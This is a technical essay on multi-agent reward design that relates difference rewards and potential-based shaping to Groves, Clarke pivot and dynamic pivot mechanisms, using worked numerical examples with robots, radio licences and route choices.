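Here z lists every agent's action, z_−i lists everyone's except agent i's, and G(z) is the team's score. The constant β is positive, and D_i can be any function that does not take agent i's action as an input. The difference reward has this form. For robot 1, D_1 can be the score the team would get without robot 1.

Suppose β is 1 and robot 2 is at B, so D_1 is 6. Robot 1 gets 16 − 6 = 10 for going to A and 6 − 6 = 0 for going to B. If robot 2 is at A, D_1 is 10, and robot 1 gets 0 for A and 6 for B. In both cases, robot 1's reward is higher when the team's score is higher.

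This holds for any D_i. If agent i switches its action and the others do not, z changes to z' but z_−i stays the same, so

g_i(z') − g_i(z) = β[G(z') − G(z)].

When agent i switches actions, its reward therefore rises if and only if the team's score rises. Tumer and Wolpert call a system with this property "factored". Its Nash equilibria are the combinations of actions where no agent can raise the team's score by switching alone.

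The proof is the one for Groves payments with different symbols:

| | Groves mechanism | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| What agent i chooses | A report | An action |
| The part that guides the choice | Own value plus externality term, v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x) | The team's score, G(z) |
| The part that cancels | h_i(v̂_−i) | −D_i(z_−i) |

A robot has no private valuation, so the team's score replaces both of the first two terms. For the same reason, the designer can choose β freely, because the designer, unlike the organiser of a Groves mechanism, sets the agent's whole reward.

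### What the subtraction is for

The team's score would be a factored reward even with D_i = 0, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose each of 100 agents adds either 0 or 1 to the score, and all are still choosing at random. An agent's own choice changes the score by 1, while the choices of the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference of 1 reached twice its standard error. If the designer subtracts what the other 99 contribute, the agent needs to try each action only once.

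Tumer and Wolpert measure this with what they call learnability, which compares how much the agent's own action affects its reward with how much everyone else's actions do. Under mild approximations, they find that learnability is highest when D_i is the average of G over agent i's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed. They call the resulting reward the Aristocrat utility. If robot 2 is at B and the designer gives robot 1's two actions equal weight, the average is (16 + 6)/2 = 11, so robot 1 gets 5 for A and −5 for B.

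That average can be hard to compute. A simpler choice is to replace agent i's action with a fixed default c_i, which gives the wonderful life utility,

G(z) − G(z_−i, c_i).

The default can be the agent's absence, as in the first example, or one of its own actions. With A as the default and robot 2 at B, robot 1 gets 0 for A and −10 for B, so the gap is again 10.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, compared rewards for learning agents on the problem of packing 20 items into as few bins as possible. A separate agent chose the bin for each item. After 200 steps, the agents averaged 7.84 bins when they learned from a common team reward and 3.52 when they learned from the wonderful life utility. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, used 6.00, and annealing combined with the wonderful life utility used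 3.32.

In Tumer and Wolpert's test, each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, and the aim was to bring the group's average error close to 0. With 1,000 agents, the Aristocrat utility did up to 20 times better than a simple search. The wonderful life utility scaled less well, improving only about as fast as random selection as the number of devices grew.

The choice of default can matter just as much. Wolpert and colleagues also had 100 agents each choose three of four music formats, where an agent's satisfaction depended on its own tastes, its neighbours' choices and the price of each format. One version used choosing no format as the default, which they describe as essentially the Groves mechanism. Another used choosing all four, and it did better by a factor of more than 100.

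Every agent has the same best replies under both defaults, so the gap must come from learning. When the default is all four formats, the reward is minus the value of the one format the agent leaves out. When the default is no formats, the reward is the value of the three the agent picks. All three vary with what the other agents do, which probably makes this reward noisier. Wolpert and colleagues took the result as evidence of a shortcoming in methods borrowed from economics, but it is weak evidence about Groves mechanisms as economists use them, because people in those mechanisms report values they already know and don't have to learn from the payments.

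### Comparison with the Clarke pivot rule

The Clarke pivot rule gives a concrete test of Garrido-Merchán's pairing of Groves-type transfers with difference rewards. Adding an honest agent's own value to its Clarke transfer gives

[v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x)] − max_y Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(y).

Like the difference reward, the Clarke rule gives agent i a total with it minus a total without it, but the two rules calculate the second total differently. Suppose robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at B. The difference reward removes robot 1 and leaves robot 2 where it is, so it subtracts 6. The Clarke rule subtracts what the others could have achieved if they had chosen without robot 1. Robot 2 would then have gone to A, so the rule subtracts 10. Robot 1 ends up with 10 under the difference reward and 6 under the Clarke rule. Moving to B would lower what it receives by 10 under either rule.

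A designer could use either subtraction, since neither depends on what robot 1 does. The Clarke version requires solving the team's problem again with each agent removed in turn, which is impractical if the team turned to learning because nobody could solve the problem directly.

The difference between reports and actions matters more. In a Groves mechanism, the organiser chooses the outcome after seeing all the reports, so an honest report is best whatever the others do. Here, each robot's action directly determines part of the outcome. Robot 1 should go to A if robot 2 goes to B, and to B if robot 2 goes to A, so it has no dominant strategy.

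Suppose the sites hold crates instead of samples, and lifting one takes two robots. The crate at A is worth 10 and the one at B is worth 6. If both robots are at B, each gets a difference reward of 6 − 0 = 6 and would get 0 by moving to A alone. They can stay at B indefinitely, although the team could score 10. A Groves mechanism would collect the reported values and send both robots to A.

By Garrido-Merchán's standard, then, the pairing is a structural analogy. The subtracted term cancels in both settings, but in the mechanism honesty is a dominant strategy and leads to the best outcome, whereas the robots can remain at a poor outcome even when each plays its best reply to the others.

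### The same subtraction in policy gradients

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each trial, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the reward times the slope of log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the chosen action a. Suppose robot 2 stays at B and robot 1 picks each site with probability 0.5. If the parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, the slope is 0.5 after a trip to A and −0.5 after a trip to B. With the team's score as the reward, the update is 16 × 0.5 = 8 after A and 6 × (−0.5) = −3 after B, which averages 2.5.

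Now subtract 11 from the score. The update becomes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 after A and −5 × (−0.5) = 2.5 after B. The average is the same as before and the random variation has gone. For any baseline b that does not depend on the action taken, the average effect on the update is

Σ_a π(a) ∇log π(a) b = b ∇Σ_a π(a) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) applies this to teams. During training, a central network estimates the value of each combination of actions. Agent i's baseline is the average of these estimates over its possible actions, weighted by its current policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The Aristocrat utility subtracts the same kind of average.

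Unlike h_i, the baseline depends on the agent's policy because of those weights, although it does not depend on the action the agent draws. If robot 1 chooses A with probability p, the baseline is 6 + 10p. Subtracting it leaves robot 1 with 10(1 − p) after A and −10p after B, which averages 0 for every p. A robot that chose its whole policy to maximise this average would therefore have no reason to prefer A. The algorithm works because it treats the baseline as a fixed number when it calculates each update.

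### Shaping the rewards of several agents

Researchers extend shaping to teams by using stochastic games, which are MDPs with several agents. The next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. Agent i has its own potential Φ_i and receives γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s) on top of its usual reward. Other agents may have different potentials or none.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of such a game unchanged. They hold the other agents' policies fixed and add up agent i's shaping rewards along a run. As with a single learner, the sum telescopes to −Φ_i(s_0), regardless of whose actions change the state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of all agent i's policies by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same.

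Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove the converse, that an added reward that does not come from a potential changes the equilibrium in some game. Only player 1's actions have any effect in their counterexample, so it is the single-learner counterexample with other players added. Like the single-learner theorem, theirs requires a potential of 0 in every state that ends an episode.

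With several learners, a poor potential can change which equilibrium they reach, as well as slow learning. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they do not. The game's three equilibria are taking the safe branch and matching on either of the two actions.

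A helpful potential is 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 after a match and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 1. Entering the risky branch then adds 5 to the reward, matching adds another 5, and failing to match subtracts 10. A misleading potential is 15 after a failure to match instead of after a match. Under both potentials, the shaping rewards total −5 on every route to the end of the episode.

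Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times. The agents settled on the best outcome in 72% of runs without shaping, 100% with the helpful potential and 0% with the misleading one. The misled agents instead settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. They took about 10,000 episodes to settle, compared with about 29,000 for the unshaped agents.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates, which Devlin and Kudenko extend to several learners, suggests why. The misleading potential gives both agents high initial estimates for failing to match. By the time they have corrected these estimates, agent 1 has probably learned that the risky branch leads to −10 and stopped taking it, so they get few chances to discover that matching gives a reward of 10. A single learner that explored enough would eventually discover this, because no other agent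 would be changing the problem while it learned.

A fourth group of agents received rewards that did not come from a potential. They got 10 for entering the risky branch, 30 for failing to match there, and 5 for being in the start state, which made no difference to their choices. Failing to match was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe branch. These agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

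### Difference rewards over several steps

The alignment proof treats each agent's behaviour as one choice, so it covers less when designers calculate a difference reward at every step, as they usually do. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, prove that in any given state, a difference reward and the team's reward rank an agent's actions in the same order by immediate reward. But the subtracted term depends on the other agents' state, which agent i's earlier actions may have caused.

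Suppose robot 1 can spend its first step either holding a door open for robot 2 or walking to a sample worth 4. If robot 2 gets through the door, it reaches a sample worth 10. On the second step, each robot collects any sample it has reached. The team scores 10 if robot 1 holds the door and 4 if it does not.

If robot 1 holds the door, its difference reward on the second step is 10 − 10 = 0, because robot 2 is already at its sample and no longer needs robot 1. If robot 1 walks off, its difference reward is 4 − 0 = 4. Robot 1 therefore learns to leave robot 2 behind the door, which lowers the team's score by 6. The designer can avoid this by subtracting what the team would have scored if robot 1 had been absent from the start, since robot 2 would then never have got through. But this requires simulating the whole task without robot 1.

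Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deduce from the converse of the shaping theorem that such tasks must exist. They propose two ways to combine difference rewards with potentials:

- Counterfactual as potential (CaP) gives agent i the team's reward plus shaping, with the team's score without agent i as the potential.
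- Difference rewards incorporating potential-based shaping (DRiP) gives agent i its difference reward plus shaping from a potential that the designer writes by hand.

CaP keeps the equilibria of the team's reward. With γ = 1, robot 1 gets an extra 10 for holding the door on the first step, when robot 2 reaches a good position, and loses that 10 on the second step. Holding the door is therefore worth 10 in total, compared with 4 for walking off. DRiP keeps only the equilibria of the difference reward, so it would not fix robot 1's behaviour.

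### The 2014 experiments

In the first task of Devlin and colleagues, 100 agents are on a beach with five sections. Each agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring section. A section with x agents has value x e^(−x/7), which is highest at x = 7, and the team's score is the sum of the five values. The best arrangement puts 7 agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, which scores about 10.3. Spreading the agents evenly scores about 5.7.

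An agent that receives the value of its own section will leave the crowd, where the value is about 0.002, if it can get about 2.55 by becoming the eighth agent in another section. With difference rewards, the agent will stay, because staying gives it about −0.0003 and moving gives it −0.024. The reward for moving is lower because an eighth agent slightly reduces the value of the section it joins.

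Over 30 runs of the one-step version, agents with difference rewards did better than agents with the team's score, and those did better than agents with the value of their own section. DRiP did best, and converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But the potential used for that result gave each agent 10 for being in a section assigned to it by number, and the assignments put 72 agents in the middle section and 7 in each of the others. This is already the best arrangement, so a designer who could write this potential would have little need for the agents to learn.

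Devlin and colleagues also tried three less informed potentials. One of them, which encouraged agents to go to slightly overcrowded sections, made the final result worse with both the team's score and difference rewards. In a five-step version of the task, CaP, which needed no advice from the designer, did better than both the team's score alone and the team's score shaped with the hand-written assignments.

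The second task has four agents on a grid with four points to observe, one worth 5 and the others worth 1 each. Only the best observation of each point counts, so the agents should spread out. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, where they all started. On a 100-by-100 grid where 5% of actions failed, DRiP scored 196% more than difference rewards alone. This is better evidence than the beach result, because the potential contained no information about where the valuable points were. On the same grid, agents rewarded only for their own observations did better than agents with plain difference rewards, so removing the noise from other agents is not always enough.

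Mannion and colleagues later gave the beach task a second objective. There were 70 agents of one type and 30 of another. A section scored well on one objective if it had a suitable number of agents, and on the other if it had an equal mix of the two types. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better on one objective without being worse on the other. The task has 19 such outcomes. The table also gives the average hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores is covered by the outcomes found in a run. It can be at most 3.35.

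| Reward | Pareto-optimal outcomes found in 50 runs | Average hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 16 | 3.32 |
| Team's score, with a potential that favours the middle section | 0 | 2.85 |
| Team's score | 0 | 2.16 |
| Team's score, with a potential that favours spreading out | 0 | 1.97 |
| Value of the agent's own section | 0 | 1.94 |

The three versions based on the team's score have the same equilibria. One potential improved the results considerably and the other made them worse.

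### Potentials and potential games

Game theorists use "potential" in a different sense. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) defines a potential game as one with a function φ of all the players' strategies such that, whenever one player switches strategy, φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Difference rewards with β = 1 turn a one-step team task into a potential game in which φ is the team's score. If the agents take turns switching to actions that raise their own rewards, every switch raises φ. If there are finitely many combinations of actions, the switching must eventually stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

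A shaping potential Φ is a function of the state, and its differences cancel over an episode, so replacing one Φ with another leaves the equilibria unchanged. The differences in φ, however, are the players' incentives, so changing φ can move the equilibria. In the crate problem, for example, raising the value of the crate at B changes φ and can make B the better place to meet.

Shaping and potential games do share some mathematics. Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as a gradient on a graph of states. Candogan and colleagues draw a graph of a game, in which each point is a combination of strategies and each arrow shows what one player gains by switching strategies. In a potential game, these gains are the gradient of the potential function φ.

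They then split any finite game into three parts. In the potential part, the players' gains from switching strategies form a gradient. In the harmonic part, the gains run in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The nonstrategic part adds to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other players' strategies, so it doesn't change the gains from switching and therefore doesn't change the equilibria. Both h_i and the added amount in Tewolde's theorem have this nonstrategic form.

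The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff is the average of that payoff over the player's own strategies, with the other players' strategies held fixed. The Aristocrat utility with equal weights subtracts this average from the team's score, so it removes only the nonstrategic part. In a game with two players and two strategies each, the payoff table has eight numbers, and the nonstrategic part accounts for four of its eight dimensions.

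### Neutral for each agent, but not for the group

The nonstrategic part does affect whether an equilibrium is good for the players. For players, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one of them without being worse for another. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if they cooperated, but each of them gains by defecting. Suppose an organiser now takes 4 from each player whose opponent cooperates:

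| Choices | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | 0, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither player can affect their own charge. A player still gains 2 by defecting against an opponent who cooperates and 1 by defecting against one who defects, so both still defect. Both would have preferred mutual cooperation before the charge, but mutual defection is now the only Pareto-optimal outcome. Candogan and colleagues prove that a suitable nonstrategic addition can make the Pareto-optimal outcomes coincide with the equilibria in any game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

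The charge doesn't make the players better off. They make the same choices and still get 1 each, and the charge has only made the alternative worse. An organiser could also do the reverse and pay each player 4 when the other cooperates. This would turn the game on the right, whose equilibrium is efficient, into the prisoner's dilemma on the left. The players would then have a reason to make a deal with each other, as the bidders did in the auction with refunds, even though neither would have a reason to change their own choice.

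Shaping with fixed potentials cannot have this effect, because agent i's shaping rewards add up to −Φ_i(s_0) whatever anyone does. From a given starting state, every agent therefore ranks combinations of policies as it did before shaping, and the same combinations are Pareto optimal. In contrast, h_i can vary with the other agents' reports, and a difference reward's subtracted term can vary with their actions.

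## Groves payments in a sequential decision problem

A government rents out a radio licence for two years, one year at a time. Firm 2 values the licence at 6 a year. Firm 1 values it at either 10 a year or nothing, with equal probability, and can find out which only by holding it for a year. Everyone discounts the second year by a factor of γ = 0.9.

If firm 2 has the licence for both years, the total value is 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. If firm 1 has it first, the government can give it to whichever firm values it more in the second year, and the expected total is 5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 12.2. Firm 1 should therefore go first, although its expected value for the first year is lower than firm 2's.

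Only firm 1 knows its chance of success, and after a year only firm 1 knows the outcome. A mechanism that collects reports only at the start cannot use the outcome. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010), each member reports its type again in every period. The types together form the state of an MDP. The organiser takes the actions, following the policy that maximises the expected discounted total of everyone's reported values, with payments in every period.

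### The team and pivot payments

The simplest payment rule gives each member the others' reported values as they arise, which is the Groves payment with h_i = 0, spread over time. Yoon calls this the team mechanism, a name from Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013). In the example, firm 1 receives nothing in a year when it holds the licence and 6 in a year when firm 2 does. Its expected total is then 12.2, the same as the group's, so it wants whatever is best for the group. Firm 2's expected total is also 12.2, and the government expects to pay out 12.2 in all.

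The dynamic pivot mechanism charges each member for the loss it causes the others, in the present and in the future. Write θ_−i for the others' current types and W_−i(θ_−i) for the highest expected discounted total the others could get from now on if they chose without member i. After the organiser takes action a, the others get their values for a now, and the best they can expect later is γE[W_−i(θ'_−i)]. Member i pays the difference, so the transfer it receives is

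t_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(θ_j, a) + γE[W_−i(θ'_−i)] − W_−i(θ_−i).

Without firm 1, firm 2 would have the licence for both years, so W_−1 is 11.4 in the first year and 6 in the second. When firm 1 takes the licence in the first year, its transfer is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 11.4 = −6. In the second year it pays another 6 if it keeps the licence and nothing if it gives it up. Firm 2 never pays, because it gets the licence only when firm 1 has no use for it.

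Firm 1 expects to lose 1 in the first year and gain 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 in the second, which comes to −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. This equals what its presence adds to the group's total, 12.2 − 11.4. If firm 1's chance of success is q, its expected payoff from going first is 13.6q − 6, which is positive when q is above about 0.44. This is also when going first is best for the group, so firm 1 has no reason to misstate its chance.

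### The agent-independent term as a potential

The last two terms of the pivot transfer are a shaping reward, although Bergemann and Välimäki do not discuss reward shaping. The potential is W_−i, and the state is the list of the others' types. The formula uses the expected potential of the next state rather than the actual one, which makes no difference on average. The dynamic pivot mechanism is thus the team mechanism plus potential-based shaping.

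The same holds for every payment rule in the family that Yoon calls dynamic Groves mechanisms. Yoon builds each rule from a function of the others' types and happens to write it Φ_i. Rearranging Yoon's formula for a single period gives

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(θ_j, a) + γE[Φ_i(θ'_−i)] − Φ_i(θ_−i).

Setting Φ_i to 0 gives the team mechanism, and setting it to W_−i gives the pivot mechanism. Over the whole run, the shaping terms telescope to h_i, which equals −Φ_i at the others' initial types, so member i cannot affect it. For firm 1 under the pivot rule, h_i is −11.4, which the government collects as 6 in each year, since 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4.

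In this setting, the agent-independent term and potential-based shaping are therefore the same quantity, counted either once for the whole run or period by period. Groves payments here have intermediate steps, which they lacked in the earlier comparison, so a learner's whole policy no longer has to be treated as a single choice.

The pivot rule changes the others' rewards in the same way that a designer changes a learner's rewards by using the optimal values as the potential. Member i pays nothing if the organiser does what would have been best for the others, and otherwise pays the amount the others lose. The transfers to members are therefore never positive, so the organiser needs no outside money in any period.

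The guarantee of honesty is somewhat weaker than in the static case because it requires the others to report honestly. If they do, honest reporting is a member's best choice in every period, whatever the history and the others' current types. The condition is needed because the organiser uses the others' reports to forecast their next types. If those reports are false, the forecast can be wrong by an amount that depends on the action, and the shaping terms then no longer cancel. Since past reports are public, another member might also adjust its later reports to what a member said earlier.

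Athey and Segal also wanted the transfers to add up to zero, which in general no choice of h_i can achieve. Their mechanism balances the budget but guarantees only that honesty is best on average, given a member's beliefs about the others' types.

### Moving payments in time

Suppose the government adjusts firm 1's transfers using a potential that is −10 in the second year if firm 1 held the licence in the first, and 0 otherwise. If firm 1 goes first, its first-year transfer changes by 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, so it pays a deposit of 9. It gets 10 back in the second year, which is worth 9 in the first year at a discount factor of 0.9. Firm 1's expected payoff from going first is therefore still 0.8.

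Shaping can change a stream of money only by adding a fixed charge of Φ(s_0), which may be 0, at the start and by changing the dates of payment. Bergemann and Välimäki likewise note that a transfer needed for today's decision can fall due later, as long as its present value stays the same.

The deposit is neutral only if firm 1 discounts money at the rate the government assumes. Suppose one unit of money next year is worth only 0.8 now to firm 1 because it borrows at a high rate. Without the deposit, going first is worth −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 to it. Paying 9 now to get back 10 next year costs it 1, which lowers the value of going first to −0.4, so it would understate its chance of success to avoid the licence. A learner does not have this problem if the designer shapes its rewards with the same γ that the learner uses to discount them.

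Uniqueness results for the payments therefore come in two strengths. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) proves that if types can be anything, every efficient mechanism that makes honesty a best response in this sense is a dynamic Groves mechanism. Yoon credits Cavallo (2008) with essentially the same result. The theorem fixes each member's expected total payment, up to h_i, but not its timing.

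Yoon's proof for restricted types uses a method similar to treating a policy as one choice. It considers a member who lies in the first period and keeps lying so that all its later reports are consistent with the first. The organiser cannot distinguish this member from an honest one with a different initial type, so the whole sequence of lies acts like one false report in a static mechanism, and the static proof applies. This works, for example, if the initial types form an open, bounded and convex set and each member's discounted value is a bounded, convex function of its type.

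To fix the dates as well, Bergemann and Välimäki add two conditions. The first is that, after any history, a member must do at least as well by staying as by leaving. The second, which they call efficient exit, is that a member who can no longer affect any decision must neither pay nor receive anything. Their example is a facility that completes one task per period. With three tasks worth 10, 6 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the facility should do them in that order.

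The owner of the first task delays the other two by one period. Their total value falls from 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 to 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64, so the owner pays 0.96. In a one-off auction for a single slot, it would have paid 6. Under the team mechanism, the owner would keep receiving payments, 6 and then 4, as the other tasks were finished. The pivot potential falls from 9.6 to 4 and then to 0, which gives shaping rewards of 0.9 × 4 − 9.6 = −6 and 0 − 4 = −4. These cancel the later payments, so the owner pays and receives nothing more.

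Charging at other dates fails because some agents care about only one period. Suppose the government charges firm 1 only 2 in the first year and plans to collect the other 4, with interest, in the second. A firm that needs the licence for one year and values it at 3 would take it for 2, although firm 2 values it at 6. By the second year, the one-year firm no longer affects any decision, so under efficient exit the government cannot charge it the rest. If the government instead charges 8 in the first year and plans to return 2 with interest, a firm that values a single year at 7 will refuse, although it should have the licence.

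Bergemann and Välimäki prove that when such short-lived interests are possible, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies both conditions and makes truthful reporting optimal.

### A potential that depends on the agent's own report

In all the mechanisms above, member i's potential depends only on the others' types or on what the organiser has done. If the potential depends on member i's own report, the telescoping sum is still −Φ at the starting state, but that state now includes the member's first report, which the member can choose.

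Suppose firm 1 reports its chance of success as q̂, and the government sets the starting potential to q̂ and all later potentials to 0. Firm 1 then pays an extra q̂. If its true chance is 0.5, an honest report leaves it with 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while a report of 0.45 still wins the licence and leaves it with 0.35. If its true chance is 0.46, going first is worth 0.256 before the extra charge, but the lowest report that wins the licence adds a charge of 0.44. Firm 1 would therefore report 0, and the group would lose 0.256.

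An ordinary learner has no such opening, because it does not pick its start.

The potential can safely depend on what firm 1 reports in the second year if the government waits for that report before paying the credit. Firm 1 then owes the same sum back immediately, so the two payments cancel. But if the government pays the credit in advance, using firm 1's own forecast q̂ of the probability that the licence turns out to be valuable, firm 1 can gain by exaggerating. With a second-year potential of 10 if the licence is valuable and 0 if not, the first-year credit is 0.9 × 10 × q̂. Firm 1 gets 9 by claiming to be certain of success, while the expected repayment is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 at the start, even if firm 1 reports honestly in the second year.

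### An agent that can leave

Shaping lowers the value of continuing from a state s by Φ(s). A learner has to accept this, but a member firm can leave if continuing is worth less than walking away. So the organiser can safely let a member owe no more than that member still stands to gain by staying.

Suppose the government advances firm 1 an extra 1.8 in the first year and asks for 2 back in the second, which corresponds to a second-year potential of 2 if firm 1 has held the licence. If the licence proves valuable, firm 1 can gain 4 by renewing it, so it stays and repays the 2. If the licence is worthless, firm 1 gains nothing by staying and leaves with the 1.8. A non-zero potential at the end of an episode causes the same failure, except that here the agent decides when the episode ends.

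The advance also distorts the first report. If firm 1's chance of success is q, going first is now worth 11.8q − 4.2 to it, so it wants the licence whenever q is above about 0.36. At q = 0.4 it would gain 0.52 by claiming a chance of 0.45. The group's expected total would then be 10.84, compared with 11.4 if firm 2 had the licence throughout.

Such a scheme can fail even when a firm's expected gain covers its average debt. Before the second year begins, firm 1 expects to gain 2 from renewing, which would just cover the 2 it owes, but in one of the two possible outcomes the repayment exceeds the gain. This is why Bergemann and Välimäki require participation to be worthwhile after every history and for every list of types, not only at the start. Their pivot payments meet this requirement because a member's payoff from staying always equals the amount it still adds to the group's total, and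 that amount is never negative.

A deposit does not create this temptation, since a firm that leaves forfeits it. But it requires more money at the start, and a firm that wants the licence for only one year may stay away if it cannot be sure of getting the deposit back.

### Reports of whole reward functions

In some mechanisms, members report only once, but they report a whole reward function. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studies a seller who acts in an MDP where each buyer has its own reward function. The buyers submit these functions, and the seller follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. At the end of the episode, the seller charges each buyer by the Clarke pivot rule, with policies as the outcomes. This is called the Markov VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

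The state can change at random, but the buyers learn nothing private along the way that the seller needs to ask about, so truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy. We can therefore ask what happens when a buyer reports rewards that have been shaped or multiplied by a constant.

Suppose an organiser chooses the route in the earlier two-route problem, and agent 1's rewards are the earlier values, 5 for the short route and 7.2 for the long one. Agent 2 gets 4 from the short route and 1 from the long one. The short route is better for the two together, with a total reward of 9 compared with 8.2 for the long route.

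Agent 1 could shape its report with the potentials 3, 10 and 0, which lowers both of its values by 3, or it could double every reward. For agent 1 alone, both changes are neutral, because long remains its best route. In the mechanism, the results are as follows:

| Agent 1's report for short, long | Reported total for short, long | Route chosen | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | True payoffs of agents 1 and 2 |
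|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 5, 7.2 | 9, 8.2 | Short | 0 | 2.2 | 5, 1.8 |
| Shaped: 2, 4.2 | 6, 5.2 | Short | 0 | 2.2 | 5, 1.8 |
| Doubled: 10, 14.4 | 14, 15.4 | Long | 3 | 0 | 4.2, 1 |

Shaping one agent's report shapes the total by the same potential, so the best joint policy stays the same. The payments also stay the same, because agent 2 pays the difference between agent 1's reported values for the two routes, and shaping lowers both values by 3. With h_i = 0, the organiser would instead pay agent 2 an amount equal to agent 1's reported value for the short route, and shaping would reduce that payment from 5 to 2. Agent 2's incentives would still be the same, because agent 1's shaping enters agent 2's payment as part of the agent-independent term.

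Doubling agent 1's rewards doubles its weight in the total. Its preference for the long route rises from 2.2 to 4.4, which outweighs agent 2's preference of 3 for the short one. Without payments, agent 1 would gain 2.2. Under the Clarke rule, it pays 3 for the change of route and ends up 0.8 worse off, which is also how much the group loses.

A smaller exaggeration changes agent 2's payment without changing the route. Multiplying agent 1's rewards by 1.2 raises agent 2's payment from 2.2 to 2.64. The route changes only when the factor exceeds 3/2.2, or about 1.36.

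Doubling everyone's reported rewards would leave the best route unchanged, but agent 2 would have to pay 4.4 for a route that is worth 4 to it. The organiser collects payments in money, so the reports must also be in units of money. A single learner's rewards have no such fixed unit, so they can be scaled freely.

The scale also matters when an organiser adds up the scores from reward models trained on different people's comparisons. In the usual model of such choices, someone who picks the better of two responses 73% of the time gets a score difference of about 1, and someone who picks it 88% of the time gets a difference of about 2. If the organiser adds these scores, the more consistent person has twice the weight, even if both care equally about the result. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to either person's scores doesn't change which response has the highest total. Normalising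 each person's scores separately would only replace these weights with others.

### Learning the payments from data

If the seller does not know the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance, it has to learn both the best policy for the group and each agent's payment. The agent-independent term in the payment is hard to learn. In the two-route example, agent 2's payment depends on the 7.2 that agent 1 could have had from the long route. But if the agents report honestly, the seller always takes the short route, so it would never observe the reward of 8 at the end of the long one.

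Lyu, Meng and colleagues solve this by having the seller first explore the MDP widely, ignoring rewards, so that it can estimate the value of policies it will never use. It then starts choosing policies to benefit the group. Over T episodes, the shortfall compared with a seller who knew everything grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), whereas standard algorithms that learn only a good policy achieve T^(1/2). They prove that no algorithm for this problem can achieve an exponent below 2/3. The average shortfall per episode is therefore roughly proportional to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many episodes.

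*Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) considers a seller who has only a fixed set of past records and cannot explore. As the number of recorded episodes grows, the error shrinks at a similar rate, provided that the records cover the best policies well enough and the functions used to estimate values are flexible enough. The same bound applies to what an agent can gain by lying, so honesty is only approximately optimal with finite data.

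A wrong estimate of the agent-independent term does not by itself give an agent a reason to lie, as long as the agent's reports did not influence the estimate, but it can make the agent refuse to take part. If the seller thought agent 1 could have had 9.2 from the long route instead of 7.2, agent 2 would have to pay 4.2 for a route worth 4 to it. An error in estimating the others' value under the chosen policy is more serious, because its size can vary with the policy. An agent may then gain by misreporting to steer the seller towards a policy under which the seller overestimates the others' value.

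## Payments that change which behaviour is optimal

If a seller overestimates the others' value under one policy only, it in effect unintentionally pays the agent to favour that policy. A deliberate payment changes the agent's best choice in the same way. It must be larger under another option than under the current best one, and the difference must exceed the best option's existing lead over that alternative.

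### How large the payment must be

In the two-route problem, the long route is worth 7.2 and the short route 5, so a bonus for taking the short route changes the best choice only if it exceeds 2.2. A payment of 1,000 for leaving the start state by either route doesn't change the best choice, because it adds the same amount to both.

However, payments on the two routes have to be equal after discounting. A payment of 1,000 at the end of either route is worth 100 less on the long route, because that route takes one more step, so the learner would choose the short one. A non-zero final potential can change the choice in the same way.

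Write D(π) for the expected discounted total of the payments under policy π, and π* for the policy that was optimal before them. Policy π overtakes π* when

D(π) − D(π*) > V^{π*}(s_0) − V^π(s_0).

If a reward change passes the route-sum test, the left side is 0, so the change cannot close any gap. To make π optimal, a payment has to make it at least as good as every other policy, not only π*.

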